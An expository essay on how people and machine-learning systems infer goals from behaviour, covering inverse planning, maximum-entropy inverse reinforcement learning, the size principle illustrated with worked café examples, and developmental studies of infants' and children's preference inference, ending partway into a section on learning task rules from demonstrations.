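Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea with short animations of a dot moving through a maze. In most of them the maze was a grid of 17 by 9 squares, with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. At each step the dot can stay where it is or move to one of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way. A step up, down or sideways costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. Standing still also costs 1, so waiting only adds to the total. The costs stop when the dot reaches its goal.

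For each possible goal, the model calculates the expected cost of reaching it from every square. It then assumes the dot is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses better steps more often but doesn't always choose the best one. The probability of a step is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal through that step. β sets how reliably the dot chooses better steps. A step that saves one unit of cost is 7.4 times as likely as the alternative when β = 2, but only 1.6 times as likely when β = 0.5.

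Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the likelihood of the whole path under each goal. Bayes' rule does the rest:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Suppose the dot moves round a wall that has a gap in it. If it had been heading for B, the gap would have been a short cut, so going round counts against B. If the wall has no gap, the same path is much weaker evidence against B, because the dot had no short cut to take. The people who watched the animations also made this distinction.

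### Which goals people attribute

The model also needs a prior over goals, and Baker and colleagues compared several. In the simplest, the dot has one fixed goal and any detour is noise. Another lets the goal change along the way, and a third allows a subgoal, a place to visit before the final goal. Baker and colleagues also added a rule that uses only the dot's latest movement, to check whether people need to reason about planning at all.

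| Assumption about the dot | Judging the goal as the dot moves | Judging an earlier goal in hindsight | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

*Correlations between each model's predictions and people's average judgements. Each column is one experiment, with 16, 16 and 23 participants.*

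The changing-goal model did best in the first two experiments, though the latest-movement rule came close. Both predict the same goal for most paths, so only a few cases distinguish them. In one, the dot has gone round a wall with a gap in it and is now moving equally towards A and B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered the gap, while the latest-movement rule gave the two about equal probability. When the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, but the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

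Neither of these experiments tests a preference for narrow goals. A, B and C are each a single square, so none is narrower than another, and participants weren't asked whether the dot might accept any of the three. The last experiment does provide evidence on narrowness. Its maze had one visible goal, and participants were asked whether the dot also wanted to pass through a particular unmarked square. Wanting to reach the goal through that square is narrower than wanting only to reach the goal, because it allows far fewer routes.

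People saw up to four paths and, after each one, judged whether the dot would take a direct route from a new starting point or go through the square. When the dot had earlier made detours through the square, people expected it to do so again, and they became more confident with each path. Longer detours had a stronger effect. People expected a direct route when an obstacle explained why the paths passed through the square, or when the paths had no midpoint in common.

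The earlier *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, found the same gradual shift when 16 observers watched an animated mouse run to a piece of cheese. The first path fitted both "get the cheese" and "get the cheese by way of this point", and observers leaned towards the simpler goal. As they saw more paths through the same point, they moved to the narrower one.

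A goal with enough subgoals could explain every wobble in a path, but such goals have a low prior, as contrived rules do in the number game, partly because there are so many of them. The maze in the last experiment had 136 squares. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the dot had a subgoal, and had no idea where, would give each square a prior probability of less than half a percent. A single bend in a path is seldom enough evidence to overcome that low prior, but several bends at the same square can be.

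Different priors best fitted people's judgements in different experiments, which might look like picking a model to suit the data. Baker and colleagues checked this by testing which prior best explained the dots' movements, without using people's judgements. In each experiment, it was the same prior that best fitted the judgements. Participants may have been inferring what kind of goals the dots had, as well as which goal each dot was pursuing. But the mazes were simple and the goals were places, so the results support the general approach better than they support any claim about how people interpret more complex behaviour.

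### Where the preference for narrow goals comes from

Engineers call the machine-learning version of this task inverse reinforcement learning. The machine learns a reward function from demonstrations, which are records of behaviour such as a driver's trips. The basic difficulty, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour.

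Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among them. They describe each route by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the demonstrated trips. Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. This turns out to have an exponential form:

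P(ξ | R) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(R), where Z(R) = Σ exp(βR(ξ′))

Here ξ is a whole course of action and R(ξ) is its total reward after costs. The normalising constant Z(R) adds up the same exponential for every course of action ξ′ that was available. (Ziebart and colleagues leave out β, which only changes the scale of the rewards.) Researchers still use this likelihood. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) writes it as a logarithm, which makes the trade-off easier to see:

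log P(ξ | R) = βR(ξ) − log Z(R)

A reward function fits better when it gives the observed course of action a high score and the alternatives low ones. A broad goal gives many alternatives high scores. Suppose k of the available actions satisfy a goal, all equally well and with equal effort, and the person reliably takes one of them. Then the normalising constant Z is k times the exponential for any one of them, so the observed action has probability 1/k. After n independent choices, the probability is (1/k)^n, which is the size principle.

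Tenenbaum had to assume that every member of a concept was equally likely to turn up. In the planning model, this equal likelihood follows from the claim that a person who likes several options equally is equally likely to choose any of them. That claim can be wrong, but an observer can check it against how people choose. An observer who already knows the reward can also use the same arithmetic to infer what someone is avoiding. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* that the most likely constraints are then those that leave the smallest Z.

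The match with the size principle is exact only if the person always gets what she wants. The more often she does things she doesn't want to do, the less an observer can infer about her goal. Suppose a town has four cafés and twelve other places to sit, all equally easy to reach. If she always chooses a place that satisfies her, three visits to café A favour "only A" over "any café" by 64 to 1 (4^3). If she is e^5 (about 148) times as likely to choose a given satisfying place as a given unsatisfying one, the ratio falls to 51 to 1. If she is only e (2.7) times as likely, it is about 2 to 1.

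### Three visits to a café

In the reliable case, with four equally convenient cafés, an observer might initially consider the broad goal ten times as likely as the narrow one. After three visits to A, the odds would be 6.4 to 1 in favour of "only A", a probability of about 0.86. "Only A" would already be the more likely goal after two visits.

Now suppose café A is next door to her office and costs 1 to reach, while each of the others costs 4. With β = 1, a woman who would be happy in any café goes to A with probability

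e^−1 / (e^−1 + 3e^−4) = 0.87

Both goals then predict three visits to A, and the visits favour "only A" by just 1.5 to 1. With the same starting odds, the probability of the narrow goal reaches only 0.13, and seventeen visits would be needed to make it the more likely of the two.

If she has instead walked past the café next door to reach a distant one, the evidence for the narrow goal is much stronger. A woman who would be happy with any café would pick that particular distant one about 4 percent of the time. A single such visit is enough to outweigh the starting odds, and three favour the narrow goal by about 12,300 to 1.

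The town has four cafés in all these cases, but the effective size of "any café" varies. This is the number of equally good options that would give her choice the same probability. It is 4 when the cafés are equally convenient, 1.15 when she goes next door, and 23 when she goes to a distant one. Someone who makes an extra effort to reach one option reveals more about what she wants than someone who takes the nearest one. Longer detours had the same effect on the people watching the maze.

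How much cost matters depends on β:

| β | Three visits to the near café | Three visits to one distant café |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost makes no difference) | 64 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 to 1 | 420 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 12,300 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.02 to 1 | 67 million to 1 |

*Odds in favour of "only that café" over "any café", assuming she always goes to a café that satisfies her.*

The larger figures in the right-hand column may be too high, because they assume that she knows about all four cafés and has compared them. Baker and colleagues make a similar assumption, since their dots can see the whole maze. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that she has never noticed the café next door and knows only the distant one. Any number of visits to the distant café then has a probability of at least 1/20 under the broad goal, so the odds for the narrow goal can't exceed 20 to 1 however often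 she returns. An errand that takes her past the distant café every day would limit the odds in a similar way.

People also fail to think things through. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) object that adding noise to each action ignores how hard planning is. Their simulated agents search for a plan using a limited amount of computation, carry out the part they have found and then plan again. These agents sometimes double back or run into dead ends, but the method can still infer their goals. If people plan like this, an inefficient route may be a planning mistake, which would make it weaker evidence for a narrow goal than the table suggests.

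### When wants come in degrees

A woman may like A best, put up with the other cafés and find the library just about tolerable. A reward function can express this, but it then has no boundary between outcomes that satisfy her and outcomes that don't, so an observer can't count how many it allows. The likelihood provides a replacement. Turning the formula upside down gives

1 / P(ξ | R) = Σ exp(β(R(ξ′) − R(ξ)))

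where the sum again covers every available option. An option exactly as good as the one she took adds one to the total. A worse option adds a fraction and a better one adds more than one. The total is the effective size from the café example, and it works for any reward function, graded or not.

Suppose the four cafés are equally convenient and she prefers A to each of the others by one unit, with β = 1. The effective size is 1 + 3e^−1, or about 2.1. Three visits to A favour this mild preference over indifference by 6.9 to 1, and "only A" over the mild preference by 9.3 to 1. A reward function is therefore narrower the more steeply it falls away from what the person chose.

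If she has only ever gone to A, the likelihood keeps rising as the supposed preference gets stronger, so no finite preference fits best. A single visit elsewhere makes the best estimate finite, because, as Ziebart and colleagues show, the best-fitting reward makes the model's average features equal to the observed ones. After three visits to A and one to B, a model that distinguishes only between A and the other cafés fits best when it predicts A three times in four, which means a preference of about 2.2 units. Without a visit elsewhere, something else has to limit the estimate, such as a prior against extreme preferences or, as in Ziebart and colleagues' experiments, a training method that tends to keep the weights small.

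The other extreme is a reward of zero for everything. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) began by describing all the rewards under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. A zero reward is always among them, because all behaviour is optimal when nothing is rewarded, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell therefore had to add a criterion to pick out a reward that is informative about the task. Checking only whether a reward is consistent with the behaviour is much like assuming weak sampling.

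Under the maximum-entropy likelihood, the zero reward is the broadest goal. With sixteen equally convenient places in town, it gives each place a probability of 1/16, and three visits to A a probability of 1 in 4,096. "Any café" gives those three visits a probability of 1 in 64, and "only A" gives them a probability of one. Like "all numbers from 1 to 100" in the number game, the zero reward is always possible, but each visit to A makes it less probable relative to the narrower goals. If she wandered about town at random, it would become the most probable goal.

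### Options she never had

Z covers only what the person could have done. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) defines it over the courses of action that are consistent with how the environment works. If the town has only one café, the same single option satisfies both "only A" and "any café", so the two goals have the same Z and no number of visits favours one over the other. An observer who measured "any café" by the number of cafés in the country would wrongly find enormous support for the narrow goal.

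Baker and colleagues' earlier paper describes an infant study by Gergely and colleagues that illustrates the same point. An adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, most infants copied this odd method a week later, as if she had wanted to do it that way. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only a few copied it, and the others used their hands. She had no easier option in that case, so her method was weak evidence of what she wanted.

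Z includes only the options that were available to the person. If the library was open and she kept going to the café, the library counts in Z, and her choices are evidence against the goal "any warm place". A café that opens next year doesn't count, so her choices so far can't show whether she would like it.

More data of the same kind will not break such ties. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between rewards remain undetectable even with unlimited demonstrations. A noisily rational agent occasionally tries every available action, so in the long run an observer learns how it behaves everywhere it can go, but the rewards for anything it cannot reach remain unconstrained. A limited record leaves even more undetermined. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum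 Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rewards which fit the demonstrations equally well may lead to different behaviour in states that do not appear in the demonstrations.

Ties can also arise over outcomes that the observer has seen. Suppose her only choice is whether to take a bus that goes to the café half the time and to the library the other half. Her decision depends on the average value she places on the two. She might love the café and dislike the library, or the reverse, and would behave in the same way. If the bus then stops going to the café, the observer can't tell whether she will still want to ride. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when the reward can depend on where a step ends, a change in the odds of the outcomes can leave the learnt reward essentially unconstrained wherever the odds have changed.

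Many of these ambiguities are harmless in the original setting, because all the tied rewards recommend the same behaviour. They matter when a system applies what it learnt in one setting to another. Skalse and colleagues say that if the situations reachable in the two settings are very different, the learnt reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to prefer one answer over another when the data fit both. An engineer could make that bias favour narrow goals, but would have to justify the choice with something other than the demonstrations. Better evidence requires observing behaviour in different circumstances, and Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. For the woman, this could mean watching what she does in a town with more cafés.

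### What counts as one option

The count in Z also depends on how the observer divides up the possibilities, so the odds can change even when her wants and behaviour stay the same. Suppose café B has three entrances and the observer carelessly lists each as a separate destination. "Any café" now seems to allow six options, and three visits to A favour "only A" by 216 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. If A has two entrances, also listed separately, and the others have one each, the same three visits favour "only A" by only about 16 to 1.

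*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people choose as the standard formula predicts when some options are nearly the same. The study recruited 80 people online to choose a route around an obstacle and excluded three who failed an attention check. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Other participants saw two additional routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The formula treats each route as a separate option, so it predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 percent. It fell to 41 percent, so people seemed to treat the right-hand routes more or less as one option.

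If three of the four cafés were near-identical branches of one chain, and a woman with the broad goal chose A 41 percent of the time, three visits to A would favour "only A" by about 15 to 1. The standard formula gives 64 to 1. The formula exaggerates the evidence when the person chose something unusual and understates it when she chose one of many similar things. Bobu and colleagues call these errors over-learning and under-learning.

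LESS, an alternative to the standard formula, divides the weight of each option by a measure of how many similar options surround it. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model of choice, each method recovered the true reward better than the other when the simulated people chose as that method assumes. LESS therefore helps only to the extent that real people group similar options, and the evidence that they do is one small study with a simple maze.

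How strongly a planning model favours narrow goals also depends on whether it assumes people choose a whole route at once or decide at each turn. Suppose that turning left from her office leads to A and turning right leads to the other three cafés, all equally far. A woman who wants any café reaches A a quarter of the time if she picks among complete routes. If she decides at the door, and the two directions look equally good, she reaches it half the time, and three visits favour "only A" by only 8 to 1. Baker and colleagues model step-by-step decisions, while Ziebart and colleagues model a choice among whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues tested both approaches on trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The data slightly favoured the whole-route model, whose most likely route matched 79 percent of the distance driven, against 77 percent for the step-by-step model.

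Treating whole routes as choices leads to errors when the route depends partly on chance. If a bus might drop a passenger at any of ten stops, a model that counts these ten outcomes of one decision as ten choices will overrate the bus. Gleave and Toyer explain that the later "causal entropy" version avoids this by counting only the randomness in the person's own decisions.

In realistic settings nobody can list every option. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls calculating Z the main computational challenge of the maximum-entropy approach, and says Z is usually estimated from a sample of possible courses of action. Ziebart and colleagues compared each taxi trip with a limited class of reasonably good routes, largely for speed. These choices affect how narrow a goal seems, because a sample that happens to omit attractive options makes a broad goal look narrower than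 it is.

Bobu and colleagues measured how much the sample of alternative movements affects what a robot arm learns about carrying a mug of coffee. Twelve people guided the arm by hand, and the researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, when samples contained 10, 30 or 100 movements, the standard formula's conclusions from a single demonstration varied more than those of LESS. With 300 or more, the difference disappeared. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the standard formula was more consistent than LESS, though they could not say whether it was more accurate.

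LESS also requires specifying which features make two options similar, and these features depend on the person. Two branches of a coffee chain are nearly identical to someone who wants a coffee, but not to someone whose friend works at one of them.

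## Do people infer goals and preferences this way?

A planning model favours a narrow goal when the person had other, equally easy ways to satisfy a broader one. Testing whether people do the same requires varying how many outcomes or courses of action a goal allows while keeping everything else, including effort, equal. Few experiments do this. Most vary how rare the chosen thing was or how hard it was to reach, which is often related to how much the goal allows but is not the same.

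### One way to satisfy a desire, or two

The most direct test comes from Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*. In earlier models, each desire could be satisfied in only one way, such as by reaching one place. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues instead build desires from simple goals joined by "and", "or" and "then". For example, someone might want either just tea or both coffee and milk, and then a scone. The size of a desire is the number of sequences that would satisfy it, so this one has a size of three: tea then a scone, coffee then milk then a scone, or milk then coffee then a scone.

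The model assumes that people usually choose the sequence with the best balance of reward and cost, and it infers their desires from what they did. Its prior favours desires with short descriptions.

The researchers recruited 33 adults online and showed them 19 pictures of an agent travelling to one or more of three places, A, B and C. Eight pictures showed a single trip, and eleven showed trips on two days. Participants rated three possible desires for each picture on a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely").

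In one picture, the agent goes to A and then to C, though the other order would have been just as easy. An agent that wanted "A and C", in either order, would start with A only half the time, whereas an agent that wanted "A then C" would always do so. One such trip therefore favours "A then C" by 2 to 1. The two descriptions are equally long, so the prior favours neither. A third desire, "A or B, and then C", also allows two sequences, but the model rates it lowest because its description is longer. Participants, like the model, favoured "A then C".

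If the agent makes the same trip again the next day, the ratio doubles to 4 to 1. Participants also became more confident that the order mattered. This increase is more informative than their first answer. After one trip, people might have chosen "A then C" simply because it most closely described what they had just seen, but that wouldn't explain why a second, identical trip made them surer.

Across all the pictures, the model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues compared it with a simpler model that kept the preference for short descriptions but gave every desire that fitted the trip a likelihood of one. This amounts to assuming weak sampling, so the simpler model's inferences were no more certain after two trips than after one. Its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the ratings. The difference between the two correlations was probably real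 but could have been very small (95 percent interval 0.009 to 0.18).

That difference doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the simpler model leaves out both the number of ways to satisfy a desire and the cost of each. Either omission could have made its predictions worse. The trips from A to C are better evidence about size because the costs there were equal.

Participants also rated only the three desires that the full model considered most likely, so we can't tell whether they would have preferred a desire that the model ranked fourth or never considered. This also meant that the simpler model was tested only on desires selected by the full model. The researchers left out ten two-day displays because the agent would have acted inefficiently, so the high correlation applies only to sensible behaviour in a very simple world.

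### Toys from a box

Children's inferences about preferences also depend on what else a person could have chosen. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet taking five red discs from a box. In one version, the box held only red discs. In the others, red discs made up 50 or 18 percent of the toys, and the rest were blue flowers. The experimenter then put out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to pick the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

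| Red discs in the box | Chance of five red discs if Squirrel picked at random | Times children chose the red disc, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | certain | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1 in 32 | 1.29 |
| 18% | about 1 in 5,300 | 1.67 |

*The middle column assumes that the proportions in the box stay the same as Squirrel removes toys. A child who guessed would choose the red disc 0.67 times out of 2.*

Squirrel took the same five toys in every version, so children weren't just giving him whatever he had taken most often. Kushnir and colleagues also tested 20-month-olds, who watched an adult take five toys of a kind that made up either 18 or 82 percent of the box, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. The toddlers inferred a preference when the chosen toys didn't match the mix in the box. Consistent choices, time spent with the toys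 and obvious enjoyment weren't enough by themselves for them to infer one.

These results fit the size principle if each toy in the box counts as an option. "Any toy" then allows all the toys, while "a red disc" allows 18 in every 100, so five red discs favour the narrower preference by (100/18)^5, or about 5,300 to 1. If each kind of toy counted as one option, the ratio would be 2^5, or 32 to 1, in both mixed boxes. Children chose the red disc more often when red discs were rarer, which suggests that they considered how many toys there were of each kind, not only how many kinds there were.

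But the experiment can't separate size from rarity. Making red discs rarer reduces the number of toys that would satisfy someone who wants one, and also makes the discs more conspicuous and harder to find. A child who thought "he went to the trouble of digging those out" would give the same answer as one who thought "that would be a strange coincidence". The choice of toys at the end also limits what the results can show about narrowness, because neither of the other two toys was red or a disc. A child who thought Squirrel liked anything red would have made the same choice as one who thought he liked only red discs.

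In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) showed that a standard economic model of consumer choice predicts the children's answers well. The model uses the same exponential rule as the planning models and adds up how much the person likes each feature of an option, so in principle it can distinguish a liking for red things from a liking for red discs. Lucas and colleagues predict that a child who sees someone choose varied objects that are all red will infer a liking for red, but they leave testing this to future experiments.

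At first, the model didn't fit the children's answers when the box held only red discs. Squirrel could take nothing else, so his choices should have given no evidence of what he liked, yet the children chose the red disc somewhat more often than they would have by guessing. The difference could have been due to chance. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may instead have thought Squirrel could have left the toys alone. Adding this option to the model brought its predictions closer to the children's answers. If this explanation is right, the bias towards red discs should disappear when children know that Squirrel has to take something.

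Children also seem to infer how strong a preference is. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Hu and others in which 31 preschoolers saw a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had taken B more often than A, but 86 percent of the children thought it would prefer A to B. They relied on how consistently the puppet chose each toy, as they should under the exponential rule.

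There is some doubt about whether young children have the skill this explanation requires. Placi and colleagues (2020) tested whether children use the proportions of objects in a jar to predict a random draw, and found that neither 12-month-olds nor three- and four-year-olds did. The infants' results were hard to interpret, though, because they also failed a control test. If preschoolers can't predict a random draw, it is less clear how they recognise that Squirrel's draws weren't random. They may notice a surprising result without being able to predict an ordinary one, or they may be responding to the rarity of the toys in some simpler way.

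### How many people share the preference

A preference can be narrow in what it covers but broad in who has it. A child who sees an adult choose broccoli may conclude that this adult likes it or that everyone does. Very young children often don't separate one person's tastes from another's. Lucas and colleagues discuss an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik in which an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, the reverse of what most of the children liked. When she held out her hand for food, about 13 percent of the 14-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 69 percent of the 18-month-olds'.

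Lucas and colleagues explain the change as a shift from a theory that everyone has the same preferences to a theory that each person has their own. The second theory can explain more patterns of choice, so it assigns less probability to each, and a child whose family mostly likes the same foods has little reason to adopt it. As the child sees more disagreements, the second theory becomes more plausible. This account relies on the same preference for hypotheses that allow fewer patterns, but here that preference favours the broad claim that everyone likes the same things.

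Ma and Xu (2011), in *Young children's use of statistical sampling evidence*, found that two-year-olds credited someone with a preference different from their own when her choices were clearly not random, but not when she had no alternative or her choices looked random. Lucas and colleagues report a similar result from Ma and Xu with 16-month-olds, who watched an adult pick a boring toy from a box six times. If exciting toys had outnumbered boring ones in the box, the infants later offered her a boring toy 44 percent of the time. If the box had contained only boring toys, they did so 9 percent of the time. Even in the first case, they offered the exciting toy more than half the time.

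By preschool age, children assume that one person's choices reveal only that person's taste. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues (2015) had one or two demonstrators choose toys that made up 18, 50 or 100 percent of those available. When two demonstrators made the same choices, children expected others of the same kind to share the preference. They extended it to a different kind of agent only when both demonstrators had picked the rare toy. Two people with purely personal tastes would be unlikely to both pick the rare toy, so a more widely shared preference explains their choices better. Stronger evidence that someone wants a particular thing can therefore lead children to attribute that preference more widely.

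### Effort and odd movements

Infants also infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), 80 infants watched an animated character approach two others. In the first of three experiments, the character jumped a low barrier to reach one of them but refused to jump a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the other and refused only a high one. The infants then saw the character standing between the two on level ground.

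Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. They looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the character went to the target it had made less effort to reach, and 21.6 seconds when it went to the other. The pattern was the same when the character had to climb slopes or jump over gaps, so height or distance alone doesn't explain it. Frequency doesn't explain it either, because the character reached both targets equally often.

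This supports the idea that a visit to a distant café is stronger evidence of a woman's preferences than a visit to the one next door. It isn't evidence that infants consider how many outcomes a goal allows, because each target was a single character and neither goal was narrower than the other.

When actions look inefficient, adults can infer a more specific kind of goal, which is to make the movements themselves. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed 128 adults an animated character called Tim, who repeatedly jumped and slid left, then jumped and slid right. For 26 of them, the scene included coloured balls above Tim and a box on each side, so he seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 said he intended to do this. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of them said Tim just intended to make those movements. Thirty-three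 said he had a goal beyond the movements, such as reaching something that wasn't visible, and seven named both kinds of goal.

Although the goal of moving in exactly that way is extremely narrow, people won't necessarily favour it in both scenes. Schachner and Carey cite the argument from suspicious coincidences, including the example of powers of two, but point out that there are a huge number of possible movement goals. Each one therefore has a low prior, like the arbitrary sets in the number game.

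With the balls present, the movement goal had hardly any advantage in likelihood to make up for its low prior. The balls were in a fixed order and each had one matching box, so someone who wanted to sort them would have to move almost exactly as Tim did. Sorting therefore allowed about as few courses of action as the movement goal, and was far more plausible to begin with. Without the balls, no ordinary goal made the movements likely, so the movement goal could be the most probable despite its low prior. In a second experiment, 14 of the 30 people who thought Tim was moving deliberately named the movement as the goal, but none of the 30 who saw him asleep and being pushed around did.

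Schachner and Carey asked the first group whether Tim's next movement was what they had expected. Among those who named only a movement goal, 84 percent gave answers consistent with expecting him to continue the pattern, compared with 58 percent of those who named only an outside purpose. But when describing his intention, some gave the sequence of jumps and slides, while others said only that he wanted to jump or move around. "To move around" could describe almost any movement. These results therefore show that people turn to a different type of goal when an action is inefficient, but not that they always choose a very narrow one.

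### The same reach, with several possible goals

Much younger infants seem to have few expectations about which type of goal is likely. A person who repeatedly reaches for a bear on the left may want the bear or may want to touch whatever is on the left. Six-month-olds assume she wants the bear. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, tested whether three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things, make the same assumption.

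| What the infants saw first | Looking time when she reached for a different object | Looking time when she reached to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| The same object in the same place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| The same object in two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Two objects in the same place | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |

*Woo and colleagues tested 20 infants in the first experiment and 24 in each of the others. They ran the first in the laboratory and the others by video call, so only times in the same row are comparable.*

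When the first set of reaches fitted both goals, the infants looked equally long at the two changes. When the reaches varied, the infants noticed whichever feature had stayed the same. Woo and colleagues conclude that three-month-olds see reaching as directed at a goal but are open-minded about what the goal is.

The infants may instead have looked equally long because they had inferred the goal "that bear, in that place". This goal is narrower than either "that bear" or "that place", and it fitted all the reaches in the first experiment. Once the objects swapped places, the person could no longer satisfy it, so an infant who had settled on it should have found both new reaches equally surprising. We therefore can't tell from the first experiment whether the infants had settled on this narrow goal or were still undecided.

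In the other two experiments, the varied reaches ruled out that very narrow goal, and the infants still didn't treat every object or every place as equally acceptable. Adults learning a word from three different breeds of dog likewise broadened its meaning only enough to cover the examples. But "that object" and "that place" are about equally narrow, so the infants chose between them by which one fitted the reaches, not by how narrow it was.

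### Goals that come to mind

In many of these studies, the experimenter supplied the possible goals, or there were only a few to consider. In everyday life, an observer has to think of the possible goals first, and they can vary widely. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 goals that people had invented for a game in which a player launches a ball at bins, boxes and other obstacles. One goal awarded ten points for landing the ball in a basket and two for breaking a box on the way.

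They wrote each goal as a short program that scores any shot. Goals with more scoring conditions tended to reward a slightly larger share of possible shots (a correlation of 0.22), apparently because people often added conditions as bonuses. A longer description therefore does not always mean a narrower goal, and a prior that favours short descriptions may sometimes give broad goals lower probability.

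Davidson and colleagues also built a model that inferred, from players' recorded shots, which of two to eight goals the players had been pursuing. The model did better than chance, but the researchers didn't test people on the same task. The study therefore shows how many different goals people can invent, but doesn't measure how many they consider when watching someone else.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) examined that second question in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. In their study, 100 adults watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was spelling. Between 145 and 807 English words were possible, depending on the blocks. Participants could type as many guesses as they liked and remove those that no longer seemed likely.

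The researchers compared three explanations of how people guessed the word. An exact Bayesian observer would weigh every possible word from the start. Someone relying on association would see "ink" and think of "pink". In the third explanation, which combines the two, a few words come to mind by association and the observer then drops any that make the person's actions look irrational. If the person has stacked "ink" and then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" is no longer a sensible guess, because they would have to take the T off again to use the P.

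The combined model, keeping only two candidate words at a time, matched people best. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, its overlap with people's guesses was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the exact observer and at most 0.32 for association alone. Two halves of the human group overlapped with each other by 0.44. People also tended to hold on to early guesses. In one case, the first moves suggested "atom" or "custom" when the word was really "mother". After a later move pointed to other words, people and the combined model still gave the wrong words a lot of weight, whereas association alone had switched to words that fitted the latest move. This case shows that people remember their earlier guesses, but it doesn't show that they consider only a few, because the exact observer also still ranked the wrong words highly.

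Some features of the experiment encouraged short lists. A correct word earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses, so adding less likely words reduced a participant's reward. The researchers also excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participant had added guesses without removing any. This was reasonable because the instructions said to remove unlikely words, but these participants may have had the longest lists. The differences in overlap were also small. The evidence that people consider only a few goals is suggestive, and the figure of two shouldn't be taken literally.

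Every candidate in this task was a single word, so none was broader than another in the way that "any café" is broader than "that café". The size principle applies to hypotheses that the observer has already thought of. But if people do consider only a few goals, they may seem to prefer narrow ones because they haven't thought of the broader ones. Someone who sees a woman enter the same café three times may conclude that she wants that particular café. They may have reasoned that three visits would otherwise be a coincidence, or it may never have occurred to them that she was only looking for somewhere warm.

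## What happens when the preference is built into a learning system?

The designer of a learning system, unlike an everyday observer, must decide explicitly which goals the system can consider, how to measure their size, and what happens when one demonstration breaks a rule that fits all the others. Three research groups made these choices differently between 2017 and 2019, and their systems went wrong in different ways.

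### Counting the clauses of a rule

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, wanted a robot to recognise whether someone has done a task acceptably. Their task rules are lists of clauses that must all hold. A clause may require that something stays true throughout (such as keeping away from a threat), that the person eventually completes a subtask, or that one subtask comes before another. A rule with more clauses is usually narrower because it allows fewer ways of doing the task.

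Shah and colleagues were inspired by the size principle when they designed their likelihood. N clauses can be true or false in 2^N combinations, and only one combination makes them all true. They treat the combinations as equally likely, so each extra clause doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the whole rule. Ten such demonstrations favour a rule with one extra clause by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. For comparison, they also tried a likelihood that gives every satisfied rule the same score, as weak sampling would.

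In the first test, a simulated agent visited four points in a fixed order while avoiding five threats, whose positions changed each time. The size-based likelihood was better at recovering the complete rule than the size-blind one, which gave more weight to simple rules that fitted every demonstration but left out much of the task. Only the size-based learner concentrated on fewer rules as demonstrations accumulated.

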